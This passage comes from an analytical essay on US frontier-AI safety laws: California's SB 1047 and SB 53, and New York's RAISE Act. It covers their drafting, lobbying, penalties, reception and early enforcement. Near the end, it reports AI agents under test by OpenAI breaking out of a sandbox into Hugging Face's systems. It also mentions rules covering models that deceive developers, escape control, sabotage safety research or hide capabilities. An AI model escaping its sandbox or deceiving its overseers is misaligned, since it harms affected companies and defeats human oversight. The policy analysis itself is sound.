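| Unsafe release | Banned | Banned | Not banned |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Independent audits | Every year | None | None |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's training compute cost, then 30% | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million |
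| Fines without harm or imminent danger | Generally no | Yes | Yes |

The New York bill also left out SB 1047's Board of Frontier Models, its customer checks for computing clusters and its rules for companies that fine-tune someone else's model. These cuts removed many of the provisions that had drawn opposition to SB 1047. However, the New York bill went further on fines than either California bill. A developer could have faced a penalty of up to $10 million merely for failing to publish its protocol.

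Bores and Gounardes changed how they compared the RAISE Act with California's legislation as that state's politics changed. When Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, they said in a joint statement (New York State Senate, *Sen. Gounardes and AM Bores*, 2025) that their bill was "like California's new law". The two were similar on safety plans and incident reports, but the comparison made the RAISE Act sound milder than it still was.

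### Why the release ban survived in Albany

Neither Bores nor Gounardes seems to have explained publicly why they kept the release ban but dropped the audits. The most likely reason is that they had not yet had to satisfy a governor. Newsom had already vetoed a release ban, and Wiener never put one in SB 53. Wiener also had to settle Newsom's objections before the final vote, whereas Bores and Gounardes could expect to negotiate with Hochul after it. They therefore had good reason to send her a strong bill with provisions they could trade away.

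The ban may also have been easier to defend than the audits. Companies would have to pay for an audit every year, whereas few would admit to planning an unreasonably dangerous release. Bores had perhaps drawn less attention to the ban by leaving it off his list of four demands, and the new conditions on responsibility made it less threatening.

California's legislature had also passed a release ban, in SB 1047, and New York's ban was dropped in the negotiations with Hochul, so the two states differ less than they seem to.

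## How the RAISE Act was rewritten, June 2025 to early 2026

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025, but the bill did not formally reach Governor Hochul until 9 December. Companies, trade groups and safety advocates spent the months in between trying to influence her. On the day the bill arrived, she proposed replacing its entire text with that of California's SB 53. She signed the original bill on 19 December, after Bores and Gounardes agreed to replace it in the new year with a version of California's law that was stricter in a few places.

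### Lobbying over Hochul's signature

One of the most active opponents was the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by Andreessen Horowitz. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, published in October 2025, found that the group had spent at least $300,000 that year fighting the RAISE Act and other AI bills in New York. One of its lobbying contracts covered "hyperlocal activation services", which included recruiting people and organising online petitions. Its Google ads against the RAISE Act cost almost $60,000 and appeared more than 6 million times. Some of its Facebook ads gave readers a form letter to send to the governor.

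NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress asked Hochul to veto the bill. The Chamber of Progress wrote to her that the bill lacked "a clear policy rationale" and that nobody had shown it was urgent. The Verge article *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged* reported that universities also joined the opposition and that ads had reached more than two million people.

Bores told Transformer that he sent the leading AI companies a draft in autumn 2024 and another that December, and that some replied in detail. He said Californian venture capital groups declined to suggest edits and then paid to kill the bill. Wiener had made a similar complaint about the people who received his early drafts of SB 1047.

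Hochul was also raising money for her November 2026 re-election campaign. The San Francisco Public Press, citing The New York Times, reported that Bores co-hosted a fundraiser for her at a Manhattan restaurant on 3 October, which raised nearly $250,000 and included AI experts and software engineers among its guests. She later raised money in San Francisco with help from Ron Conway, an investor who opposed the bill, and Julie Samuels, president of Tech:NYC, a trade group for New York's technology companies.

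David Dayen, executive editor of The American Prospect, wrote that some of his sources thought Hochul had left the bill on her desk to collect as much money as possible from both sides. Her spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, said donations had no impact on government decisions. Neither publication gave a total for the San Francisco event, so it is unclear which side raised more.

### Leading the Future's campaign against Bores

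Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Conway, and it had raised more than $100 million. In October 2025 Bores announced a run for Congress in Manhattan, and in mid-November the super PAC chose him as its first target. Bores (2026) wrote in The Nation that it pledged to spend "millions" against him and three weeks later raised the figure to at least $10 million.

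The first attack ad came out the same week as Hochul's proposal. It told voters that the RAISE Act would "crush innovation", cost New York jobs and fail to keep people safe. The primary election was still more than six months away, and in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, the journalist Issie Lapowsky suggested the ad might also have been aimed at the governor. One of Lapowsky's sources had a "gut reaction" that the super PAC had scared Hochul.

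The ad probably came too late to influence Hochul's proposal, because her staff must have been working on it before the ad ran. The November announcement is a more plausible influence, because it showed any politician with an election coming up that sponsoring an AI safety bill could hurt their campaign. But the only evidence that it influenced Hochul is one anonymous source's guess.

Bores lost the June 2026 primary to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, so the result was hardly a rejection of the law. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Encode's Nathan Calvin said that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin sided with Bores on AI regulation, and other factors may also have helped Bores.

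### The advocates' counter-campaign

The bill's supporters had more endorsements and better polling than its opponents, but less money for advertising. Geoffrey Hinton, labour groups, startups and some investors backed it. The San Francisco Public Press counted 79 letters to legislators about the bill, 73 of them in favour. In one poll, 84% of New Yorkers supported the bill, though probably few respondents knew its details.

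The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, tried to use Leading the Future's attack on Bores to help him. In a press release on 17 November, it congratulated him on becoming the super PAC's first target and claimed that the RAISE Act would protect people from chatbots that were "already claiming young people's lives" (The Tech Oversight Project, 2025). That claim was misleading, because the bill dealt only with large-scale disasters.

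Others appealed to Hochul directly. *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, asked readers to call her office. Its author had been tracking the bill on the state's legislative website and saw that it was among the last five Hochul had not yet requested. On 12 December, after news of her proposal had leaked, more than 150 parents wrote to ask her to sign the bill without changes (Field 2025, *Parents call for New York governor to sign landmark AI safety bill*).

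By then Hochul was unlikely to sign the bill without amendments. The parents' letter and the calls may still have helped Bores and Gounardes, who were negotiating with her over how much of the bill to keep.

### Hochul's proposal and its California text

Hochul had ten days, not counting Sundays, to act on the bill once it arrived. Lapowsky was the first to report that the governor's draft replaced the entire RAISE Act with the text of SB 53, almost word for word. The draft would have given developers 15 days to report most incidents, capped fines at $1 million, and removed the release ban. A source described the message to legislators as "take it or leave it".

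Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) quoted a person familiar with the negotiations who said the draft also dropped the requirement to report security incidents. That claim was overstated, since Dayen's sources described a reporting rule with a 15-day limit. The draft did, however, drop the duty to report warning signs, such as stolen model weights, before anyone was hurt.

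AI companies and startups had been urging Hochul to bring the bill closer to SB 53, according to Axios. A Tech:NYC representative had told The New York Times that her organisation wanted the same. Three months earlier, several trade associations had been opposing SB 53 in Sacramento. Once Newsom signed it, opponents of the RAISE Act could do more than argue for a veto. They could offer Hochul a law that a Democratic governor had signed, safety groups had sponsored and Anthropic had endorsed.

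This put the New York sponsors, Bores and Gounardes, in an awkward position. Wiener had accepted the $500 million revenue test and the injury requirement for stolen weights to get SB 53 signed. In New York, the governor made the same provisions her opening offer, and the sponsors had received nothing in return for them. They had also weakened their case in September by calling their bill "like California's new law". A source told Lapowsky that SB 53 was "always meant to be a floor" and would now become the ceiling.

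Industry groups wanted different things, however. The Chamber of Progress had opposed SB 53 and wanted a veto in New York too. Lapowsky's sources said that Tech:NYC had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's during earlier talks, and that Hochul's draft ignored those preferences. If so, she didn't simply copy a lobbyist's requests, and may have used SB 53 because it was already written.

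The main public argument for copying California was uniformity. A developer that must report one incident to two agencies, in different words and by different deadlines, does extra work that may make nobody safer. Tech:NYC (2025) made this point in its statement on the signing, welcoming the alignment as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy". The argument is good for definitions and forms but weaker for the release ban, because a company could have obeyed the ban in New York without breaking any rule in California.

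New York also had little reason to pass a law that matched California's. California already required large developers to publish safety plans, which anyone in New York could read. Lapowsky observed that a copy would mainly let New York's attorney general punish violations as well, and one of her sources saw little difference between signing such a bill and vetoing it. This probably helped the sponsors in the negotiations, because they would lose little by refusing Hochul's draft, while she would have had to explain vetoing a popular bill just as President Trump was ordering his administration to challenge state AI laws.

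Hochul's stated reason for the rewrite, in the message accompanying her signature, was that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*). This was a fair criticism of the release ban, which depended on the undefined word "unreasonable". Ranjit Singh of the research group Data & Society had told Transformer in October that much would depend on how the attorney general interpreted "reasonable". But SB 53 avoids the problem mostly by leaving the standard to the developer, which does not make it more specific.

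### What the December settlement took out

City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* reports that Hochul at first treated her draft as a final offer, which the legislators would not accept. In the last week of talks, she conceded several points and they accepted the rest of the California text. Gounardes later told the San Francisco Public Press that Hochul's office had insisted on California's approach and that "we could not get them to see our point of view".

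The agreed changes became public in January 2026 in the chapter amendment S8828, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). It repeals the entire original act and replaces it with a new one.

| Provision | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the full duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on training compute | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Same as SB 53 |
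| Unsafe release | Banned | Not banned | Not banned |
| Safety plan | Describes reasonable protections | Describes how the developer "approaches" risks | Describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" risks |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Report on reasonable belief | Yes | No | Yes |
| Stolen model weights | Reportable if the theft shows an increased risk of critical harm | Reportable only if death or injury results | Same as SB 53 |
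| Distilled models | Covered above $5 million in compute | No special rule | No special rule |
| Agency that can add reporting rules | None | None | An office in the Department of Financial Services |

#### The compute-cost test

S8828 confirms the switch from computing costs to revenue. Transformer cited Safe Superintelligence, a startup led by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, as a company this would help. Observers believed it was training large models without selling anything. Under S8828, as under SB 53, a frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less has only the lighter duties and faces no fine for breaching them.

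The change also brings in some companies. The June text covered a model only if the computing used to train it had cost more than $100 million. As computing gets cheaper, a rich company might train a model above 10^26 operations for $60 million. That company would have the full duties under S8828, though the June text would not have covered it.

One of Lapowsky's sources said dropping the rule on distilled models "let China off the hook". The June text's spending threshold might have excluded DeepSeek anyway, so dropping the rule probably mattered less than the source suggested.

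#### The release ban

S8828 drops both the ban and the separate duty to put appropriate safeguards in place before release. City & State wrote that the settlement would instead require developers to provide a warning in their safety plans, but S8828 contains no such requirement. A large developer has to describe how it reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model, and to summarise the results in its transparency report. It could find a serious danger, publish a summary and release the model the same day if its own framework allowed it.

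The attorney general also lost the power to seek court orders under the act. The penalty clause that Hochul signed in December, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *§ 1422. Violations* (2026), let the attorney general ask a court for an order as well as a fine. S8828 mentions only fines. Remedies under other laws remain available, so the attorney general may still be able to obtain an order.

S8828 also drops the June text's requirements to keep detailed test records and to give state officials access to almost unredacted safety plans, though the new office could write a rule on submitting the plans to it.

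A comparison by the law firm Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), lists audits and whistleblower protection among the provisions that S8828 removed, but the sponsors had dropped both before the June 2025 vote. The duties in the signed act, listed in Counsel Stack's *§ 1421. Transparency requirements regarding frontier model training and use*, do not include an audit.

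#### The definition of an incident

The sponsors kept the 72-hour deadline but lost much of its scope. S8828 replaces the June text's broad "safety incident" with SB 53's four kinds of "critical safety incident", most of which require harm to have occurred.

The San Francisco Public Press called this the loss of the law's "preventive power". That is broadly right, although S8828 also includes SB 53's rule on models that deceive their developers.

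The clearest loss was the rule on reporting stolen weights. Gounardes' spokesperson, Billy Richling, told the Public Press that the senator's team had seen theft as "enough of a red flag" to require a report. The New York text passed in June, nearly three months before Wiener added the injury requirement to SB 53, although the newspaper presented the original New York rule as a correction of California's mistake. Gounardes therefore lost a rule that had been in both states' bills that summer.

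#### What California's text added

S8828, which replaced the June text, is weaker in some respects but stronger in others. It lowers the casualty threshold from 100 or more people to more than 50, and adds a model's escape from its developer's or user's control to the dangers covered. Unlike the June text, it also requires a transparency report for each new frontier model and regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

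The rule on honesty is also tougher in some respects. Under the original act, a developer broke the law only if it *knowingly* made a false or misleading statement in or about its required documents. S8828 applies to any materially false statement about catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith, so a careless false statement in an interview could now break the law.

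### What the sponsors won beyond SB 53

The 72-hour deadline and reporting on reasonable belief were already in the June text, so the sponsors' achievement was to stop Hochul from removing them. S8828 includes both, and both are improvements on SB 53.

New York's "reasonable belief" standard may matter more than its shorter deadline. Suppose a developer finds strong signs on 1 March that its model caused a fatal accident at a chemical plant, and its investigators confirm this on 20 March. In New York, the 72 hours would run from 1 March, because the developer already had enough facts for a reasonable belief, and the report would be due by 4 March. In California, the 15 days run from the discovery of the incident. The developer could argue that it discovered the incident only on 20 March, which would make the report due by 4 April.

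Both states have the same 24-hour rule for imminent dangers, so New York's shorter deadline matters most after the danger has passed, when officials need to find out what went wrong and whether it could happen elsewhere.

The RAISE Act requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each risk, where SB 53 uses "approaches". The difference in wording could matter because New York's attorney general can seek a fine when a large developer fails to publish a "compliant" document. If a framework said only that the company approached model theft with appropriate care, the attorney general could argue that it lacked the detail the law requires. That argument would be harder to make in California, though the law firm Davis Polk did not treat the wording as a difference and wrote that frameworks must describe these matters in detail under both laws. Neither state can use the argument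 to demand stronger safeguards, only a fuller account of the ones the company has chosen.

The most important gain is probably the new office, since named DIGIT. It can write rules to implement the law and may consider further reporting or publication requirements, for example on what a developer learned after an incident. SB 53 gives no California agency comparable powers. DIGIT could restore some of the lost detail without another vote by the legislature, but its stated powers concern information, and S8828 does not let it ban a release or lower the revenue threshold.

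Large developers have to pay for the office. Each must also file a disclosure statement before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York, and renew it at least every two years. A privately held company has to name everyone who owns 5% or more of it. The office can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file, or $365,000 a year, which alone is unlikely to worry a company of this size. The filings will give the state a public list of the developers it regulates.

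Unlike California's law, S8828 also lets the office pass the summaries of internal-use risks to other parts of government, including the attorney general.

### How the amendment became law

Legislators introduced the Assembly version of the chapter amendment on 6 January 2026, and Gounardes introduced S8828 two days later. The State Senate passed S8828 by 58 to 1 on 28 January and the Assembly passed it on 11 March, according to PRIA's *Relates to transparency and safety requirements for developers of artificial intelligence models*, a bill-tracking page. Hochul signed it on 27 March as chapter 96 of the laws of 2026. The amendment moved the RAISE Act's start date to 1 January 2027, a year after SB 53's.

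The original act was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after Hochul signed it. Richling had told the Public Press in January that if the amendment was not finished by then, "we are not doing our jobs correctly". The legislature passed the amendment in time but did not send it to Hochul until 20 March. On paper, the release ban and the $10 million penalty therefore appear to have been in force for eight days. Neither Cooley nor Davis Polk mentioned the gap in its guide for companies.

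The long delay was another concession. If Hochul had signed the original act without a deal, its duties would have begun more than nine months earlier.

### The penalties compared

Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) cited reports that Hochul preferred a flat maximum penalty of $1 million, as in California. The sponsors got her to accept $3 million for later violations. Both figures are a tenth of those in the June text.

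The table gives the maximum penalties for a developer that spent $200 million on computing to train its model. SB 1047 set its fines at 10% and then 30% of that amount, while the other laws use fixed sums.

| Law | First violation | Later violation | What can lead to the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | $20 million | $60 million | A violation that causes death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or an imminent threat to public safety |
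| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | $10 million | $30 million | Any breach of the rules on safety plans, safeguards, release, incident reports or honesty |
| SB 53 | $1 million | $1 million | A missing document, a false statement, an unreported incident or a breach of the developer's own framework |
| RAISE Act as amended | $1 million | $3 million | The same kinds of failure as in SB 53 |

The fines are not directly comparable because different conduct triggers them. If this developer never published a safety plan but nobody was in danger, it would have faced no fine under SB 1047 and up to $10 million under the June text. Today it would face up to $1 million under either law.

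The order changes if the developer releases an unreasonably dangerous model that then helps someone kill hundreds of people. SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of $20 million, and the June text of the RAISE Act would have allowed $10 million. Under SB 53 and the amended act, the developer would face no fine for the release itself if it had followed its own framework, told the truth and reported the incident on time.

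Repeated violations widen the gap between the maximum fines under the two current laws. If a court counted ten separate violations, a company could be fined up to $10 million in California and $28 million in New York. Both states could also fine a company for the same false statement.

None of these amounts is large for the companies concerned. New York's $3 million maximum is about 0.6% of a year's revenue even for a developer just above the $500 million revenue threshold. The leading developers take in billions of dollars a year, as the San Francisco Public Press pointed out. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 53 minutes, and SB 1047's $60 million would be little more than two days' revenue. The June text would also have let the attorney general ask for a court order holding back a new model, which could cost such a company far more.

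## How advocates and critics judged the two laws when they were signed

The groups that had campaigned for the two laws called them wins. Economic Security California Action headed its statement on SB 53 "Victory!". Lima-Strong (2025), in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*, quoted Sunny Gandhi of Encode calling the law "a notable win for California and the AI industry as a whole". In a New York State Senate press release, Gounardes called the RAISE Act "an enormous win for the safety of our communities". The journalist Edwards (2025) saw SB 53 very differently in *California’s newly signed AI law just gave Big Tech exactly what it wanted*.

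Hamid Ekbia, who directs an institute on autonomous systems policy at Syracuse University, took a middle position. In *California's AI Transparency Law 'Best We Could Hope For' in Current Climate* (Munoz, 2025), he said SB 53 was perhaps the best anyone could hope for while the political mood was against regulation. He contrasted this with a world where people were more eager to rein in big corporations.

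These people were often answering different questions. "Win" had at least three meanings, and each needs its own evidence.

| Meaning of "win" | Evidence it would need | Who argued in these terms |
|---|---|---|
| Better than no law | Companies disclose, report or keep to something they would otherwise have dropped, at a reasonable cost | Wiener, the California sponsors and Anthropic; the trade groups disagreed |
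| Better than the law advocates could have got by waiting | A stronger bill was out of reach, or these laws made later bills easier to pass | Ekbia and Bores |
| Enough to reduce the risk | Companies test, secure and release their models differently | Gounardes and Anthropic's Jack Clark; Edwards disagreed |

### Better than no law

Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to test their models and adopt safety protocols, according to Senator Wiener's office, but the promises were voluntary. SB 53 lets the attorney general seek a fine from a large developer that breaks its published framework. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* described SB 53 as the first enforceable American framework for the most advanced AI systems.

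However, companies still write these frameworks themselves, and Edwards pointed out that the law does not require safety testing. The law may even discourage ambitious promises, because vague ones are harder to break. The sponsors' best reply is that companies now have to weaken their commitments publicly, since a large developer must publish and justify any material change to its framework.

Most frontier developers other than Meta had already signed the European Union's AI Code of Practice, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. Those companies already had to write safety frameworks, so SB 53 mainly added a requirement to publish them. The law required considerably more of Meta.

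This supports Anthropic's argument for a level playing field, at least in part. Anthropic feared that competition would push companies to cut their safety work, and Newsom's working group had also warned of a race to the bottom, as KQED reported. But SB 53 only makes such cuts harder to hide. Every developer could weaken its framework at the same time, announce the change, and still comply. The argument needs evidence that a company kept a costly safeguard because it would have had to announce removing it.

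#### Information for the state and the public

Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project made a more modest case, telling the San Francisco Public Press that disclosure was "evidence-generating policy". Nobody yet knew what harms AI would cause, he argued, and disclosure would help legislators target later rules. Jessica Newman, who studies AI risk management at UC Berkeley, likewise expected SB 53 to produce public information that would reveal signs of threats in time. Andreas Stuhlmüller, chief executive of the AI company Elicit, went further and said the bill would help provide "all the evidence we need" for policy decisions. That was too optimistic, since the signed law doesn't require developers to report a theft of model weights unless someone is hurt.

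Critics on the safety side replied that nobody would check the information. The Public Press noted that SB 53, unlike SB 1047, gives the state no authority to see what companies redact from their safety plans. Ekbia objected that SB 53 puts the burden on whistleblowers instead of holding companies accountable, and Oakland Privacy was disappointed by how few employees the law protected.

The leaders of Newsom's working group worded their support carefully, saying in a statement published by the Governor of California (2025) that SB 53 "moves us towards" their principle of "trust but verify". Wiener had already removed the independent audits, the bill's main means of verification. Disclosure can still be useful without audits, because outside researchers can compare companies' reports and ask about gaps. To show that it was useful, the sponsors would need an example of an official or researcher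 who learned something important from a required document and acted on it.

### The case that the laws did more harm than good

Free-market advocates were also divided over SB 53. Neil Chilson, who writes the newsletter Out of Control, thought that the risks were small, that the law would do little to reduce them, and that its costs outweighed its benefits for companies of every size, though he considered it less onerous than SB 1047. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* was more favorable, arguing that the law left room for experiments while giving the state the data it needed.

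#### Paperwork

There was little evidence on the cost of compliance. A researcher writing for AEI had leading language models read the RAISE Act and estimate the work it would require of a frontier company. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. The researcher took this range as a sign of how unpredictable the costs were.

The figures are models' guesses, so they are weak evidence. But even the highest, 2,810 hours, would cost about $560,000 at $200 an hour, or roughly 0.1% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold. The more serious objection is that the work has no benefit, which an estimate of hours cannot settle.

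#### A patchwork of state laws

Companies also complained about having to follow different rules in different states, but by early 2026 the two frontier laws were a poor example of this problem. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, judged the laws' differences meaningful but minor and stressed their "overwhelming convergence". Singer was not a detached observer, since he had been a lead writer of the working group's report. But Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, also found that Hochul's changes had brought the laws closer together, though some remaining differences could affect companies. A developer can meet both reporting deadlines by following New York's shorter one.

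The complaint is stronger against state AI laws in general. In January 2026, Dean Ball, the former White House AI adviser, warned in Hyperdimensional's *The AI Patchwork Emerges* that a true patchwork was perhaps likely. His examples were bills on news media, health insurance, chatbots for children and pricing software. He did not discuss SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

#### Company size as a measure of danger

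The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and their allies had objected to the revenue test in the letter that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted. Chilson agreed, writing that a model trained with 10^26 operations "doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it". He considered the exemption for smaller developers a way to build a coalition, not a principled choice.

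Chilson also worried about large companies outside the AI industry. He cited an estimate that about 9,100 American companies had sales above $500 million, and thought the law would discourage them from training their own frontier models. But he conceded that they would almost certainly license a model instead, whether or not SB 53 passed, and he read the law as not regulating companies that did so.

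The objection to a revenue test is sound, but it is mainly a reason to cover more developers. Industry critics also disagreed on this. Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz said SB 53 risked squeezing out startups, while the trade groups complained that it did not cover small developers.

Ball offered a better test in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, a proposal for a federal law that he published three days after Newsom signed SB 53. He would have required safety disclosures from companies that spent more than a set amount on AI research and development each year. This would cover Safe Superintelligence, which had no sales, but exempt companies with small research budgets.

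### What Dean Ball actually wrote

SB 53's supporters valued Ball's approval because he had been an early critic of SB 1047. Project Liberty's technology policy newsletter *From veto to victory* (2025) quoted him calling SB 53 and the RAISE Act "technically sophisticated". The phrase "a victory for reasonable voices" is sometimes attributed to him, but it does not appear in his newsletter essays of August 2025, October 2025 or January 2026, and his judgement was more mixed than the phrase suggests.

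Ball assessed both bills on 21 August 2025 in Hyperdimensional's *What's up with the States?*, before Wiener made the September cuts. He liked that they applied to the largest companies and let developers choose their own methods. He called them "pseudoregulatory", meaning the state would enforce rules that companies had written for themselves. He also hoped they would give America an alternative to Europe's more demanding code. He praised the drafters' technical understanding, humility and restraint as "worthy of applause".

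But Ball also had several doubts:

- The bills concentrated on catastrophic risks, which were not the main harms the public was experiencing.
- Later legislatures could easily turn the disclosure rules into detailed commands.
- SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident could produce a flood of reports about deceptive models.
- Audits might turn safety protocols into box-checking exercises.
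- The drafters had purely digital AI in mind, and the same rules might one day apply to companies that build robots.

He wrote that he did not entirely see whom the laws would help.

The signed version of SB 53 was closer to Ball's preferences. Wiener removed the audit requirement and limited the rule on deceptive models to cases that show a materially increased catastrophic risk, much as Ball had suggested. There is no evidence that Wiener made either change because of him.

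Ball also used a different comparison from the sponsors. He preferred SB 53 and the RAISE Act to laws in Nevada and Illinois that restricted the use of AI for mental health care, which he considered unworkable and self-serving. He thought the catastrophic risks were plausible enough for governments to manage. His view amounts to saying that the bills were well made for AI legislation, not that they would make anyone much safer.

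### Better than waiting

Bores and Gounardes argued that New York had to act soon. Their press release cited a warning that the chance to set up effective AI governance might not last, and called the RAISE Act "a new floor". Bores said it would "begin setting the rules of the road". If they were right, accepting a weaker law in 2025 could be better than holding out for a stronger bill that never passed.

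Wiener, by contrast, warned at the September hearing that if the state did nothing and something went badly wrong, the reaction could crush innovation. Anthropic similarly told legislators that the choice was between developing rules "thoughtfully today or reactively tomorrow". Both assumed that waiting might well produce a tougher law, but only after a disaster, and advocates who wanted a tougher law would be unlikely to choose to get it that way.

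The sponsors could also hope to strengthen a law once it was in force. Drew Liebert and David Evan Harris, who work on technology policy for the advocacy group California Common Cause, described the state's progress in 2025 as incremental. In *California Is Getting Its AI Act Together* (2025), they wrote that it was too early to celebrate and that more work lay ahead in 2026. Gandhi praised SB 53's "adaptability", an odd choice given that Wiener had removed the attorney general's power to update the law's scope.

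The best support for this hope came from sceptics of regulation, who feared the same outcome. Ball expected the bills' authors to have many ideas for further laws. Chilson advised small developers to plan as if their exemption would shrink or disappear once politicians had the will to change it.

#### Could a weak law displace a strong one?

Some safety advocates feared that the laws would make stronger regulation less likely. Politicians might point to a disclosure law as proof that they had dealt with the problem, or copy it when they might otherwise have passed something stronger. Congress might also adopt it as a national standard and stop the states from going further.

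The first danger is the hardest to test. Ball doubted that either law would persuade the public that "we regulated AI", which suggests that people would keep demanding more rules.

New York offers some evidence about the effects of copying SB 53. In October 2025, Transformer reported that insiders thought Hochul was unlikely to veto the RAISE Act, especially now that SB 53 had passed, but worried that she would weaken it. Two months later she did, replacing its release ban with text from SB 53. But SB 53 may also have made it easier for her to sign any bill, and the New York sponsors still won some additions to the California text. Without knowing whether Hochul would otherwise have signed a stronger bill, it is unclear whether SB 53 displaced one.

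The fear of a federal ceiling was reasonable too. OpenAI welcomed SB 53 as "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government", and in October Ball proposed one possible bargain. He would have made safety disclosure a permanent federal duty, building on SB 53, in exchange for barring states from passing new laws on AI disclosure, pricing, discrimination or mental health for three years. California could not have passed a tougher disclosure law until those three years ended.

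In November, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argued against using the law as a national standard, citing the working group's warning that "Transparency alone is insufficient". This objection is compatible with supporting SB 53 in California, because a modest state law can be a useful first step but a poor federal standard if it stops other legislatures from going further.

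### Enough to reduce the risk

Few supporters claimed that the laws were enough. Clark came close, saying SB 53 would create "real accountability" and "keep everyone safer", and Gounardes made a similar claim for the RAISE Act. Wiener called SB 53 "very light touch". In the interview *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*, he also credited SB 53 and SB 1047 with raising the issue of AI safety in national and international debate, which is a political achievement but does not by itself make any model safer.

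The online forum post *What are the theories of change behind SB53 and the RAISE act?* said that neither law would do much on its own. Its author did not necessarily see this as a failure, and asked whether the laws were symbolic, marginally useful or groundwork for something larger.

Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with threats to humanity's survival, criticised SB 53 for requiring developers to report stolen model weights only if the theft causes injury. She told the Public Press that such a theft should be a "huge, huge red flag" because it makes the whole model insecure and is what leads to the injuries.

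The Public Press also criticised SB 53's fines, calculating that a $1 million penalty for an event that killed or injured 50 people would be $20,000 a person. The figure is misleading because SB 53 fines large developers for breaking its disclosure rules or their own frameworks, not for causing deaths. Tsalidis still thought a small fine was better than none, since AI companies were "very transactional" and would otherwise have no reason to comply.

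Catastrophes are rare, so a few years without one would not prove that either law worked. Better evidence would be that a developer delayed a release, improved its security or added a safeguard because of its legal duties, and would not have done so under its voluntary policy.

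## The laws in use during 2026

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027, so only California's law has been tested in practice. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of releasing a model without safeguards that the company's own framework required. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and Cal OES concluded that SB 53 did not require a report. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the break-in, but under older, more general laws.

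### Frameworks and incident reports

SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks online but not to register with the state, so the law creates no official list of who has complied. At a hearing on 10 August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying, according to a CalMatters transcript. She did not name a company that had failed to publish a framework. OpenAI accepts that the law applies to it and treats its Preparedness Framework, which ranks the risks of its models, as the document SB 53 requires.

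SB 53 has not stopped companies from weakening their safety promises. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cited a recent safety index in which the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned commitments to pause development near certain red lines. The law allows such changes if companies publish and justify them. Anthropic had argued in 2025 that a law covering every developer would relieve the pressure to cut back on safety. The index is evidence against that argument, although nobody knows what the companies would have done without the law.

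Even less information is available about incident reports. Cal OES has opened a secure portal where developers and the public can submit them confidentially. Bauer-Kahan asked Jonathan Snow, the office's deputy director for homeland security, whether any had arrived. He did not answer the question, but said that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the summer's incidents and that OpenAI's had not met the threshold. The first annual summary, due in 2027, should give the number of reports.

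Snow also told legislators that his office had briefed frontier developers on their reporting duties after those incidents, and that it was still setting up standard procedures for responding to extreme AI events. By then, the law had been in force for more than seven months.

### The Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI

The Midas Project, one of the groups OpenAI had subpoenaed in 2025, made the accusation in February about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released days earlier. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the model was OpenAI's first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards to keep such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these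 safeguards.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were not required. It said they apply only when a model has both high cybersecurity risk and long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for extended periods), and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. The company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode read the same documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

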